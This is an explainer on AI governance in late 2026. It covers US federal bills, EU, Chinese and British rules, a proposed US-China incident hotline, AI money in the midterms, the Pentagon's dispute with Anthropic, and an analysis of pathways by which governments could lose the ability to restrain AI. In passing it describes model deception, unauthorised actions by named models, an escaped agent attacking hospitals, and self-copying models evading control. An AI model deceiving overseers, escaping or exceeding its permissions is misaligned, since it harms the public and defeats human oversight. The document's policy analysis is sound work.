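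The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent verification organisations would assess models, and the Act would set no binding federal safety standards. However, according to the Bureau of AI, the revised bill would penalise near misses and extend incident reporting to deception by models. It would therefore probably cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, which the state laws might not. It would also guarantee the outside assessors a place inside the companies.

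The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the testing. Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), comparing inaction on AI with Congress's failure to regulate social media. Because approval is tied to release, the licence itself would come too late if staff were already using the model to build its successor.

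The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

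The Act's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Their outline was accompanied by a statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), in which Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, for example, companies would not face routine government testing until September 2028.

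Some of that wait would be spent hiring staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined an earlier federal blueprint, warns that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE approach while there are so few companies. Private assessors could grow more easily if dozens of companies reached the frontier, but each assessor would want to keep its clients, which could make it less independent.

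None of the three bills can bind anyone yet. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats will control. Trump still opposes federal legislation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, and that would require far more Republican support than the one sponsor the bills have now.

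### The case for lighter rules

Some critics of heavy regulation prefer the accord to any of these bills. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. In November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Londono (2026) argued that the likelihood of a veto gives lawmakers a reason to write light rules that address the main dangers without sacrificing innovation.

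Speed supports this view. If the companies keep their word, each will have an outside auditor three months after signing the accord, while government testing under the SAFE AI Act would take effect a year and a half after passage. If the president would sign a modest law but veto a strict one, the modest law would also bind companies sooner.

Limited knowledge is another reason for caution about regulation. The Carnegie report accepts part of this argument, as do other supporters of regulation. A detailed federal testing standard could become as outdated as compute thresholds have, and companies would keep spending money and engineers' time to meet it. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than new competitors can.

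Still, the case for light rules is stronger against detailed instructions than against a duty to allow inspection. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in effect made this distinction in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and it asked for mandatory, independent audits and government standards. An audit requirement can leave companies to decide how to build their models, and it would also apply to companies that never signed the accord.

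Senate negotiators already had a draft compromise in September that would have gone further than Cato's approach. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable precautions, so it can adapt as methods change. But a court may not decide what counted as reasonable until years after an accident.

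### The European Union

The EU has already passed the kind of law that Congress is debating. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, so a regulator can find out about a model while it is still in training.

The AI Act's testing, security and reporting duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The postponement of other parts of the Act, such as the rules on high-risk uses, does not affect these duties.

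The largest fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model or have independent experts do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

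A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Most leading American developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

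There is already some common ground with the American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. One published framework can therefore serve several regulators, which weakens the complaint that every new law adds an entirely new burden.

On paper, the EU has more enforceable power over frontier developers than any other institution with published rules, but its reach depends on its market. If a company trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research, it has not placed the model on the European market, and the Commission would struggle to interfere. The Commission could threaten to remove the company's other products from Europe, but removing them would also hurt the Europeans who use them. Its power to fine is only four months old, so companies do not yet know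 how readily the Commission will use it.

### China and Britain

China regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do little to limit how DeepSeek or Alibaba uses a new model internally.

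China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such a rule could apply during training, but the agency has not published one. Once Beijing decides to act, it faces fewer obstacles than Washington because companies seldom challenge its orders in court. However, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether it enforces them.

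In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign users' access through websites or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The controls could therefore keep a secret training method in China, but they seem unlikely to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, which matters more for misuse abroad.

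Britain has nearly the opposite strengths. Its AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testers, and it found the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But it needs companies' permission to test their models, and it cannot keep a model off the market.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain would promote during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its subjects include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring together the two countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should come after the international principles.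 For now, Britain has little influence over companies beyond its test results.

### What the United States and China could agree on now

Neither the EU nor California can tell a Chinese developer how to train a model for use in China, and Beijing has no such power over OpenAI. Only an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could bind developers in both countries. President Biden and President Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from both countries had met in Geneva six months earlier for their first formal talks on AI.

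A hotline for AI incidents is the easiest place for the United States and China to begin, because it requires neither country to give up a capability or admit inspectors. Suppose an agent escapes from an American company and starts breaking into Chinese hospitals. China could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. If American officials called at once to explain where the agent came from, which systems it was targeting and how to block it, China could limit the damage and would have less reason to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents involving nuclear weapons.

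For an AI hotline to work, the two governments would have to agree which events call for a message, keep technical staff available at both ends, and hear about incidents in time. A company in California may have 15 days to report an incident to a state emergency office, and no federal law requires it to tell Washington. An American official using the hotline could therefore know less about an escaped agent than the Chinese engineers trying to stop it. A federal duty to report incidents within hours would make the hotline much more useful.

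The governments could next agree to test models for help with biological weapons before anyone publishes their weights. Both countries would suffer from a pandemic, whoever started it. Each side could partly check the other's compliance by downloading its published models and testing them. By then it would be too late to recall a dangerous model, but each government would know that the other could prove a violation.

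Limits on training would do more to reduce the risk, but they are much further off because the methods for monitoring workloads are not ready. Chinese officials do appear to take the danger seriously. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Even if both sides are worried, neither can yet check what the other is running in its data centres.

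Even a signed agreement would need enforcement at home. China could order its developers to comply. An American president could sign the same text but would have no general statute for stopping a training run in the United States, and the September accord would let the six companies decide whether they were bound.

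## How do companies and governments influence each other?

AI companies help shape the laws that bind them, and governments can reward or punish a company without passing a law. Each side has four main ways of influencing the other.

### What each side can offer or withhold

Companies have expertise that officials lack. While CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Some legislators also want companies to supply the content of the rules. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who disputed Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", wanted companies to work out their own standards first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

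Companies also fund politics and supply the state, and countries hope they will strengthen the economy. AI groups spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Leading companies can use that fear to argue against almost any restriction.

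Governments influence companies by buying from them, licensing their exports, subsidising them and punishing them. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The Commerce Department decides whether Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants it had not yet paid to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent, which gave it a financial interest in a company it also regulates. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government tried to cut it off from every defence contractor.

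### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most AI election money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By April the network had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

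Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to that side in February (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First another $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its own gifts to an associated nonprofit could not pay for election campaigns, but this has a limited effect because a gift that covers a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

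The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's count of federal filings. They spent more than $21 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First backed him and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores finished second, so Leading the Future kept a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views.

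In the general election, Leading the Future avoided most close races. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

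The networks' records in the primaries look much better. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported won, and that Bores was the only candidate Public First supported who lost. But a group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this strategy at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI groups took as their model. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

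Election results also don't show the main effect of such money, which is deterrence. A legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against them may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar. White thinks crypto's losses have weakened this kind of fear, and the AI groups' results probably did the same. Some candidates have also survived direct pressure. The White House pressed a Utah lawmaker to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won his primary anyway, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But the donors can easily afford to try again, since the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the whole cycle equals about ten hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

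### The campaign to override state laws

Leading the Future's national rulebook would work through preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Its supporters have a reasonable case, because a company sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect write the rules for people who never voted for its legislature. Complying with fifty sets of rules would also cost a small company more, relative to its size, than it would Google.

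Supporters of federal preemption have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. That year the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that this made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

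The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all set a federal floor instead of a ceiling, so states can still set stricter rules. Suppose federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours. Under a floor, a company would still have to tell New York within 72 hours, whereas a ceiling would give it 15 days everywhere.

The sponsors have political and practical reasons to prefer a floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*), so a bill needs votes from the party that objected most to preemption. Schiff and Jacobs also represent California, whose own law a ceiling could override. On the practical side, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if it displaced state laws immediately, companies would have few binding duties in the meantime.

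A federal floor doesn't resolve every conflict between state and federal rules. A company can meet two reporting deadlines by meeting the earlier one, but it cannot obey both a state order to shut down a model and a federal order to keep it running for the Pentagon. Leaving state laws in place also gives Trump and most Republicans less reason to support the bills. The Senate's September draft paired preemption of state laws with a power to block unsafe models, and sponsors may return to some version of that trade if they need the president's signature.

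### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They require evidence that the industry deliberately and repeatedly turned the rules away from the public interest, not just that a regulated company benefited. They also count weakening rules as a form of capture.

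David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In October, Sacks had criticized a bill that he described as written by Anthropic. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

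That complaint is strong if the compute threshold alone decides which companies the law covers. About 1,600 H200s could perform 10^25 operations in six months. Assuming a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, the run would cost about $18 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Suppose the law required $50 million a year of testing and paperwork. That would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that makes $100 million a year. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

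The five parts of Amodei's plan would burden different companies.

| Rule | Who would bear most of the burden | What Anthropic might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Smaller developers above the threshold | Rivals would pay for work it already does |
| Outside testing | Developers with few safety staff | An advantage from its experience with testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that have not yet admitted any | Rivals would have to match its openness |
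| Limit on AI doing AI research | Companies that rely most on automated research, including Anthropic | Assurance that rivals must wait too |
| Power to block models | Whoever reaches the threshold first | Protection if a rival is ahead, a loss if Anthropic is |

Fixed costs such as paperwork favour large companies. A limit on capability instead disadvantages the leading company, which has to stop while others catch up. The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore fairly convincing when aimed at a low threshold for paperwork requirements, but weak when aimed at the parts of the plan that would slow Anthropic itself.

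A rule can also serve both the company behind it and the public. In the late 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support phasing them out. It expected to sell the substitutes, and the ozone layer has been recovering. Anthropic could likewise benefit if embedded evaluators became compulsory, and the public could learn more about every AI company. Legislators can reduce the risk that a rule serves only the company behind it by setting the thresholds themselves, publishing their reasons, and consulting companies that would lose from the rule.

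Some critics worry more that a company would write rules that are too weak. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) rejects Trump's opposition to regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This worry has some support, because Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic could comfortably survive, whereas Lifland's group suggested about nine months.

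In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors in startups benefit from lighter rules. Readers can't tell which policy is better from his interests or Amodei's.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it told the company to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets on its own. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

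According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second assumed the government needed it.

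After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrower Pentagon procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
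| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, though only after the exclusion |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the D.C. court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The California judge, Rita Lin, relied on what officials did. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". The Pentagon later discussed using Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

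In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on how Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains restrictions into the model, and these had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which made officials doubt that Claude would keep working. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive makes no difference. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company could still change Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

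This reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since they all regularly update their models and train them to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being called a national security threat. Contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would hide disagreements that Congress might want to settle.

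Thayer (2026) makes a serious case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not control lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will work. But this argument is a better justification for choosing another supplier than for banning Anthropic's unrelated business, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

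Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which at $100 million a year would have been worth about 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The ban on dealing with contractors was far more threatening, because many of Anthropic's customers and partners also work for the Pentagon. So a supplier can refuse particular uses fairly safely only if the government cannot punish it through its other customers. A smaller company that depended on military sales would have much less freedom to refuse.

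The government's freedom depends on having alternative suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many, but the Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its systems allowed up to 180 days. The Pentagon could switch faster if it used several models at once, and a contract could guarantee it access to one version for a fixed period. With either measure, it would still need a private company to supply the next version.

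One company's refusal will not stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance if a rival accepts the government's terms. Congress could set the same limits for every supplier by prohibiting particular uses or setting conditions for them. Until it does, the limits depend on what a few executives and officials can negotiate. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

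### Who benefits from unpublished rules?

Companies that have seen the federal testing framework have an advantage over smaller developers, who have to guess what it contains. Nolan reported that Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

It is less clear that the secrecy has favoured companies close to the administration. Anthropic attended the August meeting on the framework even though Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products, which suggests that technical importance mattered more than loyalty. OpenAI also had to limit a release in June, but officials asked it to do so and negotiated the details, whereas Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. The difference could reflect favouritism, or it could have arisen because Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass.

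Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because the standard is secret. The secrecy also gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials, even if those officials have never favoured anyone. An executive who does not know the rules may avoid criticising the person who applies them. A published record of each decision would let rejected companies compare their treatment with that of others.

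### Did governments lose influence by letting companies build AI?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) traces much of this dependence to who built the technology. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and public agencies helped design the protocols that still carry internet traffic. When companies commercialised the internet in the 1990s, governments understood its foundations and could still influence them. By contrast, private firms built today's leading AI models with their own money and for their own purposes. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024.

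Kim argues that governments can no longer foresee where the technology is going or influence it, and that even the companies learn what a model can do only after building it. This explains why the state depends on company engineers better than it explains the state's power to act. The US government had built no part of Fable 5, yet it took the model offline within hours. It had much more trouble judging whether the bypass that prompted the order was dangerous.

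Kim proposes that governments follow the example of genetically modified crops, where they decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that these were safe. She does not want governments to build rival models, just as they did not run competing crop research programmes. Her approach works well for AI in hospitals, public services and power grids, but less well for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because such a model may never reach the point where those rules apply.

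Genetic engineering also offers a precedent for rules inside the laboratory. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health required the researchers it funded to follow safety guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, long before any product reached a farm. It could do this because it was paying for the work. AI companies raise most of their money privately, so a government that wants similar control has to pass a law or attach conditions to something else the companies need, such as chips, electricity or public contracts.

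## Could governments lose the technical ability to restrain AI?

A new technology is easiest to change early on, when people understand its effects least. In 1905 a town could easily have restricted cars, but nobody could foresee how many people they would kill or how far the suburbs would spread. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but so many homes, shops and jobs depended on driving that change had become slow and expensive. David Collingridge called this problem the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980).

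Governments need more than legal authority to control technological risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also lists technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support. A government can gain one of these while losing another. For example, Congress could pass a strict AI law in 2030 and find that nobody had the technical means to enforce it.

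Acting late on cars was expensive, but Barnett argues that acting late on AI could be impossible because some of the changes that would prevent it are permanent.

### What governments would need to keep

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but the argument is also meant for governments that see no need for a halt today. It concerns whether major governments would still have the option of stopping further development if they came to believe it was unacceptably risky.

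Under the halt to AI development that Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread over many sites. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, which makes the plan far less costly than switching AI off.

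That concession works only while no "catastrophically dangerous" model exists. Barnett's broad definition covers a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help build such a model, and one that someone could modify to do either. A model that was good enough at AI research would therefore qualify even if it had never harmed a customer.

Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the finished file fits on an ordinary disk. A company that deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival government. Both governments would then have to monitor how people used even small computing clusters.

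Barnett lists 15 developments, or "pathways", that could remove the option to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new methods and inference scaling |
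| Dangerous models | | | Development; release of the weights; release of models that can run and spread without people |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Most of the political obstacles are reversible or at least negotiable. A government can admit inspectors whom its predecessor refused, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons under the START treaties even though they deeply mistrusted each other. But governments could not reverse or negotiate the spread of a dangerous model that can copy itself to new servers. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a model, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

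The ratings are one researcher's judgements and are less precise than the table suggests. For example, Barnett rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that very wide proliferation might be effectively permanent. The links between the pathways are more informative. They show that eight of the other 14 pathways can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model.

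### How automated research could defeat limits on researchers

A model that can do AI research makes limits on that research less effective. When those limits fail, algorithms keep improving, so it takes less compute to train another dangerous model, which can weaken the limits further.

A ban on large training runs might not stop AI research, even if governments regularly interviewed leading researchers. If a company had already trained a model that could do much of those researchers' work, its staff could truthfully tell inspectors that they had stopped while copies of the model looked for more efficient training methods on a few servers. If the copies found a tenfold improvement, a run that had needed about 16,000 H200 chips for six months would need 1,600. A second tenfold improvement would reduce that to 160, few enough to escape monitoring designed for large data centres. The model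 trained on those 160 chips might be a better researcher than the one that found the improvements.

Inspectors could break the loop by monitoring what the company's models are doing, which Barnett regards as the minimum response once a dangerous model exists. The loop would also be much slower if new methods needed large experiments, because the monitored data centres would have to run them. Barnett's argument therefore depends equally on how much AI can discover with few chips and how clever the models become.

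### Testing the argument for early action

Barnett's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some developments that would end governments' ability to restrain AI are irreversible.
2. Nobody can reliably see the point of no return before passing it.
3. Preparing now costs little compared with losing the option.
4. Governments should therefore prepare now instead of waiting for clearer signals.

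The claim about irreversibility is strongest for published weights and training methods, which nobody can take back. It is weaker for chips, which wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a government that loses track of one generation could still track the next. Barnett also accepts that governments would need less of this monitoring if they settled for less certainty, such as through liability or company reporting. Even if governments could no longer enforce a training ban, they could still screen DNA orders and repair software.

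Recent evidence supports the claim that a point of no return may pass unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. It published this judgement in November, nearly four months later, after seeing extensive private data. If assessors with that much access cannot tell whether a company has crossed its own early-warning threshold, a legislature is unlikely to notice in time.

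But this premise doesn't establish when the danger will arrive. Nobody could see the point of no return in 2015 either, and a worldwide chip register would have been premature then. The case for acting in 2026 needs some evidence that the point may be close.

Barnett asserts that preparation is cheap but does not measure the cost, which varies considerably among the proposed measures. Requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents costs them little, as California's law shows. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software suggests that basic location checks are affordable too. Monitors that could resist tampering by a foreign government's engineers do not exist yet, and developing them could take years. Barnett would also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud providers instead. That would make chips easier to locate, but universities and startups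 would depend more on a few companies, some of which compete with them.

The greatest harm might come from abuse of these controls. Barnett suggests that new chips should have to prove their location continuously in order to work. Whoever controlled that check could accidentally switch off a hospital's computers, or deliberately shut down those of a newspaper. Regular interviews with AI researchers would give a government a list of experts and a pretext for questioning them. Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same system as halting it. A president could also use that system to let one loyal company keep training while every competitor had to stop, which could concentrate power in a way that restraint should help prevent.

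Some designs would make this harder. The agency that sees the data could be given no power to shut anything down, and a court could be required to approve each shutdown order. Foreign inspectors would also help, because a government would have to deceive them to exempt a favoured company. But these protections slow the system down, and a government dealing with an escaped agent would be tempted to suspend them.

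The argument also assumes, without saying so, that preparation would preserve the option. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitors, tracking AI capabilities, and talking to China. None of these stops a company from improving its algorithms or training a dangerous model, which are among the pathways Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse. These measures would let governments stop quickly once they decided to, but even a complete register of chips would be of limited use if that decision came too late.

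### How close the AI Futures Project thinks it is

Forecasts of automated AI research are the most relevant to timing, because it would speed up several pathways at once. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Three months earlier, even the one who expected this soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

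Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model.

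The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

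Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. This narrow range is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods use figures from Anthropic or from METR's report on Anthropic, so one bad measurement could skew several estimates at once. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that they would change the overall conclusion.

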